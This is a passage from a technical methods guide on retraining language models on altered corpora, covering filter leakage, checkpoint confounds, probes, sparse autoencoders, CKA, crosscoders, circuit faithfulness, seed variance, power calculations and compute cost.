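Leakage occurs when instances of the pattern remain in the altered corpus after filtering, so the model can still learn from them what the researcher meant to withhold. The basic audit is to read a random sample of what the filter let through and estimate how many instances remain in the whole corpus, as Yao and colleagues did with 4,000 sentences. Misra and Mahowald also tested whether a plausible amount of leakage would matter. They assumed that they had missed 300 phrases, a deliberately high figure, and added 300 scrambled ones to a corpus without the real phrase. The scores barely changed, so a few hundred stray examples probably don't explain the 47%. Dai and colleagues did no such audit and acknowledge that they don't know how much leakage their corpora contain.

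Patil and colleagues reduce leakage by making their filters deliberately too broad, which also removes more text that could have stayed. This is sensible when the aim is to remove every instance of something. Leong and Linzen needed accurate counts of active and passive sentences, so they used a narrower filter and accepted that it would miss some passives (24 of 500 in a check).

The last control is to measure the altered corpus to check that the manipulation was as large as intended. Leong and Linzen tested whether a verb becomes more acceptable in the passive if it seems to describe doing something to an object. They put "last" into sentences written with verbs like "drop", which produced text such as "lasted it into the water". In the stronger condition they altered 70% of each verb's active transitive uses. But only 13% of the uses of "last" are active and transitive, so this changed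 just 9.1% of all its uses, compared with 37.3% for "cost" and 46.4% for "resemble". The passives of "cost" and "resemble" consistently became more acceptable, while those of "last" did not, which would look like a counterexample to the hypothesis if the changes had not been counted.

### Losing a word, a topic or a style

When a construction occurs mostly with certain words or in certain kinds of text, removing it also makes those words or texts rarer in the training data. For example, English passives are more common in scientific prose than in conversation, so a model trained without them is trained on less scientific prose and proportionally more conversation. It may then do worse on passive test sentences because they resemble scientific prose.

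In the extreme case, a filter removes a word altogether. Models that had never read Leong and Linzen's invented verb gave low scores to every sentence that contained it, active or passive. The scores rose with exposure and matched those of ordinary verbs only after about 1,000 occurrences. If a filter deletes every sentence with "defenestrate", the model's failure on "the editor was defenestrated" is not evidence about passives, because the model would fail on any sentence with that verb. To learn about passives, the researcher has to leave the verb in other sentences, as Patil and colleagues' narrow filters do.

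The same problem arises with facts. Nadkarni and colleagues tested whether a model learns that Paris is the capital of France from documents that mention both. They took the stretch of training that ended when the model first answered such questions correctly, and replaced the documents in it that contained both names. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would get by always giving the most common answer. When they replaced every document with either name, the model did not learn the facts at all. But this removed between 17% and 44% of the documents, so the model also missed much other information about places like France. The milder alteration is therefore more informative, even though its effect was smaller.

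Altered word frequencies can also distort the score. Misra and Mahowald correct for this by dividing the probability of a phrase by the probability expected from the frequencies of its words in that model's own corpus. To avoid a different distortion, Wang and colleagues scored only the sentence with "laughed me" instead of comparing it with "made me laugh". Their alteration removed examples of "made me laugh", so the gap between the two scores could shrink even if the score for "laughed me" stayed the same.

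### Training from scratch or from a checkpoint

For each of these experiments, Nadkarni and colleagues started from a checkpoint, a copy of a network saved partway through training, and repeated only the next 150 or 500 steps with altered documents. They kept everything else the same as in the original run, including the order of the remaining documents and the size of the changes to the weights. This takes less compute than training a new model each time, which makes it practical to experiment on models with billions of weights.

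But a checkpoint has already been trained on earlier data. When the model still learned that Paris is the capital of France, it may have relied on earlier documents that mentioned both, or it may have connected the two through other documents. Training from scratch on a filtered corpus, unlike continuing from a checkpoint, would rule out the first explanation, apart from leakage. If the feature already exists at the checkpoint, continued training without the evidence shows only whether the feature survives, just as closing a kitten's eye shows whether existing connections last. Starting from an early checkpoint reduces the problem, though a model can learn a good deal from a pattern before any test detects that learning.

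The timing of the alteration also matters. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) marked training texts with faint noise at different points in a run and found that later marks were easier to detect in the model. They also added benchmark questions and their answers to the data, and by the end of training the model had largely forgotten those that appeared only four times. An alteration near the end of training can therefore have a larger effect than the same alteration spread over the whole run.

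Using a checkpoint from a longer run as the baseline for a shorter run from scratch also saves money, but it can make the altered model look better even if the change in data had no effect. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained from start to finish on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a run of 160 billion. The checkpoints consistently did worse after training on the same number of tokens. Unlike the complete runs, they had not gone through their whole schedule of step sizes.

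Checkpoints are more useful for planning. Bordt and Pawelczyk made ten alterations in one run from scratch, replacing 1.8% of the training data without changing the total amount. This works only if the alterations don't affect one another's results. To check this in advance, they continued training from a checkpoint with the data for one alteration at a time and measured the outcomes of all of them. They found no interference among the alterations they tested this way. The same method did detect interference between benchmarks, where training on the answers to one set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 percentage points.

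## Measuring whether the same feature or circuit formed

Most of the comparisons so far used a test score as the measurement m. A score shows whether the altered model can still do something, but two networks can reach the same score in different ways. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) trained small Transformers from different seeds to keep track of nested brackets, with a target accuracy of 99.99%. McCann estimated how much each part of one network mattered and used the estimates to predict the effect of removing the corresponding part from the others. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69.

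A network can also contain a feature that its task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A simple classifier could still predict the tense of new sentences from one network's activations with 82.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The accuracy was 82.9% for a matched control network trained on the same number of sentences of mixed tense.

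Much of this information came from outside the altered data. The networks started with word vectors pretrained on ordinary text, in which tense varies. In a test on the full dataset, replacing these vectors with random ones lowered the classifier's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. In a retraining experiment, such word vectors would cause the same problem as starting from a checkpoint.

### Probes

Researchers call the classifier in this experiment a probe. The most common kind is linear. If h stands for the activations at one position and y for the property, it computes

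p(y | h) = softmax(A h + b)

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, and A and b are fitted to labeled examples. Separately trained networks can represent the same property along different directions, so each needs its own probe. This creates a problem for retraining experiments. To fit a probe for a withheld pattern, the researcher has to show it labeled examples of that pattern, and the probe may learn from them what the network never did.

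Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the probe could only memorize. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with an extra layer of units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success is much weaker evidence about the network.

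Comparing probes by the gap between the two scores can also reverse their ranking. A probe on the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model, was slightly more accurate than one on the second layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had the larger gap (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer probably made it easier to recognize individual words. Accuracy and the gap could also rank an altered model and its baseline differently.

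Control tasks have weaknesses too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table solves them for every word in the probe's training data. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the probed network had random weights, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. Fitting the same probe to an untrained network is therefore worthwhile too. Where possible, the researcher should also fit the probe on kinds of sentences that both corpora contain, and use the withheld kind only for testing.

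### Single units

Another approach is to count the selective units in each network, such as units that respond much more strongly to faces than to objects. But researchers can't match a unit in the baseline to one in the altered model by its number. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so the numbering is arbitrary.

Matching units by their responses is of limited help. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 study that searched two networks for groups of units that could reproduce each other's activity, and found only very small groups in the intermediate layers. A network can also spread a feature over many units, none of them selective, so finding fewer selective units doesn't show that the feature is gone.

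### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features from a large dictionary, using only a few at a time. Its two steps are

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z lists how active each feature is, σ sets most of these values to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. In a common version, training lowers

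L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ z_i

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. A version called TopK has no second term and keeps only the k most active features.

Dictionary features have no shared numbering either. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two dictionaries by pairing up their features so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The paper counts a feature as shared if it has the same partner whether matched by encoder weights (W_enc) or decoder weights (W_dec), with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

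Paulo and Belrose kept the language model fixed and trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's seed. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two dictionaries of 32,768 features had 42% of their features in common. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the overlap was 30%. Even when they trained nine autoencoders for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the others.

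Smaller dictionaries are more stable across seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match across seeds in a dictionary of 512 features, 87.0% in one of 4,096, and 54.5% in one of 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for a dictionary of 15. But a small dictionary may have no separate feature for something as rare as "a beautiful five days".

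Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. Removing these unstable features changed the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but the autoencoders divided that region differently. A feature with no match therefore does not necessarily represent information that the network lacks.

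A researcher needs to fit two dictionaries to the baseline model and measure how much they differ before comparing the baseline with the altered model. If 58% of the features had no match between the two models, that would be no worse than the mismatch Paulo and Belrose found within a single network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting stability across seeds for every sparse autoencoder. A plausible description also doesn't show that training produced a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Heap and others in which autoencoders trained on random, untrained Transformers also produced features with plausible descriptions.

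Retraining the language model adds another difficulty. Rotating the activations that pass between a Transformer's layers, and adjusting the weights that read and write them to match, gives a network that does essentially the same thing with different directions. McCann took nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds and applied an autoencoder from one to the activations of another. The reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average. McCann then fitted the rotation R that minimizes

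‖X_B R − X_A‖²

where X_A and X_B contain the two networks' activations on the same text. After this rotation, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on its own network.

McCann also found that the feature directions in separately trained dictionaries matched closely *before* the rotation, with average similarities above 0.9. This is odd if the networks use randomly rotated directions. Perhaps the dictionaries started from the same random weights and kept some of the resemblance. Paulo and Belrose learned that the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, had used one seed for all of them, and suspect that this is why another team managed to match its features. Whatever the cause, similar directions in two dictionaries don't show that the networks share features. Testing one network's dictionary on the other's activations, after alignment, is more informative.

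### Comparing whole layers

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching altogether. The researcher runs both networks on the same n inputs and puts the activations of one layer into a table X for the first network and Y for the second, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is close to 1 if inputs that are similar to each other in one network are also similar in the other. Rotating the activations or scaling them all by the same factor makes no difference. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks from different seeds and used CKA to find each layer's counterpart in the other networks. It picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression.

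CKA can also be high for networks that have nothing in common. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data, which for two layers of p units each simplifies to

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

With 4,096 units, two unrelated sets of random numbers would have a CKA score of about 0.98 on 100 inputs, and still 0.29 on 10,000. A corrected version, debiased CKA, gives about zero in both cases. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a paper on identifying which language model another was derived from, reports the same bias and remedy.

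Similarities among the inputs can also raise the score, because two images with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations even in a random network. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two image networks whose weights they had scrambled with noise, and got a CKA of 0.99. A trained network and a further-trained copy of it scored only 0.95. After they subtracted the effect of input similarity, the scores fell to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. They used only 20 images, so the small-sample bias probably raised the scores as well.

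A CKA of 0.8 between the altered model and the baseline means little unless it is compared with the score between two baselines trained from different seeds and the score between a baseline and an untrained network. Even then, CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so losing a feature for a rare phrase would barely change it. Choosing inputs that differ mainly in the feature under study makes CKA more sensitive to that feature.

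### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature i has one activity f_i(x) for an input x but a separate direction in each model, so the reconstructions are

x̂_A = Σ f_i(x) d_i^A

x̂_B = Σ f_i(x) d_i^B

If d_i^B is close to zero and d_i^A is not, the feature appears to exist only in model A. Labeling features as model-specific this way is unreliable, which limits its use for finding what an altered model failed to learn.

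*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with a version of it trained further for chat. The usual crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most of these classifications were doubtful. The penalty on feature activity can shrink a feature's direction in the original model to zero even though the feature is weakly present there, or the crosscoder may use different features to represent the same information in the original model. A crosscoder that used a variant of TopK largely avoided both problems.

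Crosscoders can also miss features that only one model has. Each feature helps to reconstruct both models' activations, so training favors shared features, as Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with known answers, this found more of the features that only one model had, but usually produced more false positives too. For real models, they added a check that doesn't rely on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to map a feature's direction into the other model, and tested whether adding that direction changed both models' output in the same way.

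Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two models of different designs from scratch. Their crosscoder labeled many features as shared even though the features' directions in the two models had near-zero similarity. They conclude that the crosscoder overestimated what the models had in common. They may be right, but the low similarity isn't enough to show it, because separately trained models can use unrelated directions for the same feature. A better check is to train a crosscoder on two baseline models that differ only in seed. The number of features it assigns to just one of them estimates how many would appear to be missing even if the data hadn't changed.

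### Ablation and patching

Ablation and patching show whether a network uses what it represents, which none of the measures above do. Ablation removes part of the network's activity, while patching replaces it. For example, a researcher runs the model on "the keys to the cabinet" and on "the key to the cabinet", then copies one attention head's output from the second run into the first. If "is" becomes more likely as the next word, that head carries information about grammatical number.

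By repeating this for every part, or estimating the result, researchers assemble a circuit. They then judge its faithfulness, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, G is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the network with every part ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full network.

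A faithful circuit can contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box, and found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions. They also compared variants of a single task, such as versions with active and passive sentences. Each variant's circuit worked for the other in only 43 of 136 pairs.

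Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how consistent circuits are across inputs in the same trained model. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole blocks of units, typically 88.6% of an input's circuit consisted of parts that appeared for at least half of the inputs, compared with 3.9% for circuits of individual units. But these more consistent circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating circuits for other tasks. For circuits of individual units, the difference was 29.4 points.

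The measured overlap between circuits also depends heavily on the method used to find them. Two methods for finding circuits of heads and blocks, applied to the same model and task, agreed on only 23% of the parts that either one selected. Circuits that one of the methods found for two *different* tasks overlapped by 56%. These figures come from single networks, without retraining, so a small overlap between the circuits of a baseline and an altered model is weak evidence that they work differently. Heads also have no shared numbering across seeds, so it makes more sense to compare what the parts do, for instance by checking whether each network has a head with a high prefix-matching score, a standard test for induction heads.

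Li and Subramani also ablated an equal number of randomly chosen parts of the same types, since removing anything tends to do some damage. Shortcuts such as attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from how sensitive the output is to tiny changes, also need to be checked. In one of McCann's tests on Pythia-70m, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of just 0.05 with the real effects of ablation, while a slower method reached 0.98.

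### A minimum set of measurements

A retraining experiment needs at least one measure of behavior, one of representation and one of causal effect. Suppose the altered corpus has no sentences with a noun between subject and verb, and the experiment tests whether the model still learns to track whether the subject is singular or plural across such a noun.

The behavioral measure is how often the model prefers "are" to "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", and "is" to "are" when the subject is singular. For the representational measure, the researcher trains a linear probe to predict the subject's number from the activations at "probably" in sentences like "the keys probably are", which both corpora contain, and then tests the probe at "cabinet". For the causal measure, the researcher takes the activations at "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet", replaces their component along the probe's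 direction with the one from "the key to the cabinet", and records how far the model's preference shifts toward "is". As a control, the researcher makes an equally large change in a random direction.

The researcher should take all three measurements on the baseline, the altered model, the matched control and an untrained network. The untrained network should do no better than guessing on the behavioral test, but a probe trained on its activations may well succeed, because random weights still pass on some information about the words. Only probe accuracy above the untrained network's level is evidence of learning. Patching should have almost no effect on the untrained network's preference. Reporting the shift itself is better than reporting a ratio like faithfulness, because calculating that ratio for an untrained network would mean dividing by a number close to zero.

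If the altered model chooses the right verb and the probe succeeds, but patching changes nothing, the model may represent number along the probe's direction without using it to choose the verb. If only the probe fails, the model may represent number differently in the two kinds of sentence. A probe fitted on the withheld kind, with a control task, can test that.

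## Seed variance, confounds and cost

If an altered model scores two points below its baseline, the gap means little until the researcher knows how much the scores of baselines trained with different seeds differ. That difference depends heavily on the test.

### How much the seed changes the result

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT, a Transformer that learns by filling in missing words, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final classifier varied. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The networks were also tested on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the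 second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

A network can do well on this training data by assuming that sentences made of the same words mean the same thing. It doesn't need to tell subject from object, so chance has a large influence on whether it learns to. Retraining experiments often create this situation on purpose, by removing the evidence that would settle a question and then testing the network on that question. Models trained on the altered data may therefore vary more from seed to seed than the baselines.

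Speech recognition shows the same contrast. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech model further with six random seeds. The share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in training, but by 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection. The seed with the fewest errors on the first set had the most on the second.

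All of these networks started from the same pretrained weights. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) instead pretrained BERT from scratch with 25 seeds. They then tested whether each model's guesses about whom a pronoun refers to correlated with the real proportions of men and women in 60 occupations. Accuracy was about 63% for every seed, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

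van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) got more reassuring results in *PolyPythias*. They trained language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters (weights), with ten seeds each. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds at each size, except for two runs of the largest model, whose training error spiked and whose accuracy dropped. But models with similar accuracy got different questions right. Their answers agreed at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

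Results still vary between training runs in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when all runs read the data in the same order. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a 3-billion-parameter model benefits from training on an artificial bracket language before ordinary text. The average gain on general benchmarks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in three seeds, but the effect on grammatical minimal pairs ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either harm or benefit.

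Some of the spread comes from the test itself. Two equally good networks will score differently on a few hundred questions because each happens to get different ones right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real differences between networks, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. Test questions usually cost much less than training runs, so it makes sense to write more questions before training more networks.

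### When runs fall into two groups

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that the training data can determine how much the seed matters. They trained small Transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question begins with the "does" that belongs to "move". A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, and all the models formed new questions of that kind perfectly. Only sentences like the unicorn example, which the training questions never included, revealed which rule a model had learned.

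The models also had to copy statements unchanged, and Qin and colleagues varied those statements. All 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule when none of the copied statements had a clause between subject and verb, like "who doesn't sing" in "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move", but most models learned it when all of them had one. The copied statements thus provided indirect evidence about how to form questions.

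With a mixture of statements, the outcome depended on the seed. Some models settled on one rule and scored close to 0% or 100%, while others kept switching between rules during training and ended up anywhere in between. The outcome also depended on how many sentence structures the copied statements used. With fewer than 5, models memorized the structures. Between about 5 and 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, models reliably learned the correct rule.

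A mean is misleading when each model either learns a rule fully or not at all. Suppose eight of ten baseline models learn a rule and score 100%, and the other two score 0%. When the training data is altered, only four of ten score 100%, and the rest score 0%. The alteration made models less likely to learn the rule, but those that learned it did so as well as before. The means, 80% and 40%, could be mistaken for a partial loss of the rule in every model.

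In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) therefore analyze the share of runs that succeed separately from the average score of the successful runs. In one experiment, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to random weights, then trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% questions, most models never learned the answer format and scored near zero. With 10%, the models split into a group near zero and a group at or above the level of guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 reached roughly that level. The split at 10% also appeared in a continuous measure of prediction error, so it wasn't an artifact of marking answers right or wrong.

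Scores can also fall into two groups because the networks learned different mechanisms. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of McCoy and colleagues' 100 networks, in which those that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words occupy separate low-error regions in the space of possible weights. Small Transformers trained to match brackets also split into two groups that followed different rules. In such cases, the average of an internal measurement over all seeds may describe a mechanism that no network has.

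Splits like these also make it risky to conclude from a few runs that a feature can't form. If a feature forms in 30% of runs on the altered corpus, three runs will all lack it about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). Qin and colleagues' 50 failures out of 50 are much stronger evidence, because they imply a success rate below about 6% with 95% confidence. Reliably detecting a drop from 80% to 40% of runs requires about 20 runs per condition.

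### How many runs a comparison needs

When scores do form a single cluster, the standard error of the difference shows how much the measured effect would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. With n runs per condition and standard deviations σ_A and σ_B between seeds, it is

SE = √(σ_A²/n + σ_B²/n)

If both conditions have the same standard deviation σ, the number of runs per condition needed to detect an effect of size δ is roughly

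n ≈ 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning the experiment will detect a real effect of the assumed size four times out of five. For a spread of 3 points between seeds and an effect of 2 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 9 / 4, or about 35 runs per condition. With only three runs per condition, the effect would have to be at least 7 points for the same power. The 23-point fall that Misra and Mahowald found is well above that, but many effects in this field are not.

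Because the formula squares the effect size, halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, estimates that it would take about 11 seeds per condition to detect its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. In *ReScraper* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning web pages for training, five runs per corpus were enough to distinguish two corpora with average benchmark scores of 0.154 and 0.142. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.004, and the worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other.

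These calculations require an estimate of σ, which a small pilot study can't measure very precisely. With three runs, the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Even with six runs, Ginjala and colleagues trust their power calculations only to an order of magnitude. They calculated that one measure would need 94 seeds per condition, which is more than they expect anyone to train.

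### Pairing runs by seed

A researcher can reduce the number of runs by training a baseline and an altered model from each seed and analyzing the difference within each pair. If a lucky seed raises both scores, subtracting one from the other removes the luck. With a correlation of ρ between the paired scores, the number of pairs needed is

n ≈ 2 (1 − ρ) (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

In the example above, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the requirement from 35 runs per condition to about 7 or 8 pairs. The spread is hard to estimate from so few pairs, and allowing for this raises the number of pairs to 9 or 10.

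But a correlation of 0.8 is hard to achieve after a change to the training data. The two models have the same weights only until the first altered batch, and the differences can then grow over thousands of updates. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the prediction error of 300-million-parameter models. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Fixing the starting weights thus removed only about 23% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23 between models that share nothing else. In the example, this would save only 8 of the 35 pairs. The estimate is rough because there were only five runs per setting, but it is a reason not to assume 0.8.

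Many filtering experiments change the order of the training data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) gave their full and filtered models the same starting weights but shuffled each model's data independently. Even with the same shuffle, deleting a sentence can disrupt the order, because training programs commonly join documents end to end and cut the result into fixed-length sequences, so the deletion can shift every later cut. Replacing the sentence with text of the same number of tokens avoids this, and so does loss masking. A researcher can then measure the correlation in a few pilot pairs before deciding how many pairs to train.

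### Confounds in the training run

More seeds reduce random error but don't correct a bias that affects every run on the altered corpus. Removing text can introduce such a bias through the training procedure.

Data order is one possible confound. If the original corpus moves from easy to hard text and most of the deleted sentences come from the easy part, the retrained model reaches the hard text sooner. Replacing each deleted sentence with comparable text keeps the rest of the training schedule unchanged.

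Repeated passes over the data are another confound. One of Patil and colleagues' filters removed 18.5% of sentences. In the number of updates that would take a model through the whole corpus 20 times, it could go through the remainder about 24.5 times, which gives it more opportunity to memorize. A model trained on a matched control of the same size repeats its data just as often, so comparing with it cancels most of the bias. Extra passes don't necessarily make seeds agree more. When Ginjala and colleagues trained for three passes instead of one, the spread between seeds grew by a factor of 1.2 on their main measure.

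The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, usually gets its list of tokens from how often strings of letters occur in a corpus. A new tokenizer built from the altered corpus may split a word such as "defenestrate" into more pieces, which changes how hard the word is to learn. Keeping the original tokenizer avoids this but preserves a trace of the removed text, because a word that was common only in that text still has its own token. For most experiments, this trace is a smaller problem than the change in how words are split.

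Researchers also choose settings such as the size of the weight changes, often by testing which values work best on the original corpus. This favors the baseline. Tuning the settings separately for each corpus removes that advantage, but then the models differ in more than their data. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) shows how much settings can matter. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. According to the paper's formula, a model forms them after about 46 million tokens of training if it updates its weights after every 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and after about 400 million if it updates after every 512 sequences. At 100 million tokens, only the first model would have induction heads, even if both were trained on identical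 data. A sensible compromise is to use fixed settings for the main comparison and check that a few other values give the same result.

The choice of checkpoint can also decide the outcome. In Qin and colleagues' unstable runs, accuracy on the revealing sentences rose and fell repeatedly, so the final score depended on when training stopped. Picking each model's best checkpoint by its test score would make both conditions look better and favor the less stable one. Choosing the checkpoint in advance or averaging over several late ones is safer, and looking at the whole curve can show whether the feature merely forms later.

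### What the runs cost

A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a Transformer is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, counting every pass. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to change the weights takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some of the work of the attention heads, which matters more for long sequences.

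Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, for example 20 passes through a 100-million-token corpus, takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training a billion-parameter model on ten times as many tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰, a hundred times as many.

In *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) trained a 130-million-parameter model on a billion tokens in about 5 hours on one A100, a data-center graphics processor (GPU). Converting operations into hours at that speed gives roughly the following computing times.

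| | 100 million parameters, 2 billion tokens | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 8 GPU-hours | 770 GPU-hours |
| 8 pairs (16 runs) | 120 GPU-hours | 12,000 GPU-hours |
| 35 runs in each of two conditions | 540 GPU-hours | 54,000 GPU-hours |

The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high, because larger models often use a processor more efficiently and newer processors are faster. A matched control adds a third condition, which increases the compute needed for an unpaired design by half. Many university groups could manage even 35 runs per condition with hundred-million-parameter models, but the same experiment with billion-parameter models would take six years on one A100.

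### Cheaper designs

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use small models as proxies. Na and colleagues trained models with 130 million and 1.1 billion parameters on the same 14 combinations of scientific fields and measured how well they predicted other kinds of text. The average scores of the two sizes had a correlation of 0.907, and each small run required about an eighth of the computation of a large one. With a correlation this high, the two sizes rank the combinations similarly, but an alteration may still have a larger effect at one size than at the other. A small model may also lack an ability because it has too little capacity. If it lacks the ability even when trained on the original data, the ability's absence after training on altered data can't be attributed to the alteration. Zhao and colleagues' mixture with 10% questions taught the answer format to a half-billion-parameter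 model with only some seeds, but taught it consistently to a model with 1.5 billion. When Bordt and Pawelczyk mixed synthetic math problems into the training data of four model sizes, all but the smallest, with 179 million parameters, learned to solve some of them.

Putting several alterations into one run reduces the compute needed for each. Bordt and Pawelczyk combined ten alterations and used a public model, OLMo-2-1B, as the baseline, so they didn't have to train one. Accuracy on 10,000 questions unrelated to the alterations was 55.51% for the baseline and 55.15% for the altered model, so the combined changes did little general damage. They also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies. The method suits small additions with specific effects. They warn that altering a large part of the data could change the model's overall behavior and affect the other experiments, which rules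 out many of the removals that a controlled-rearing study needs. Because they trained only one altered model of each size, they couldn't estimate the variation between seeds. Repeating the run with eight seeds would provide an estimate and still take less than one run per alteration.

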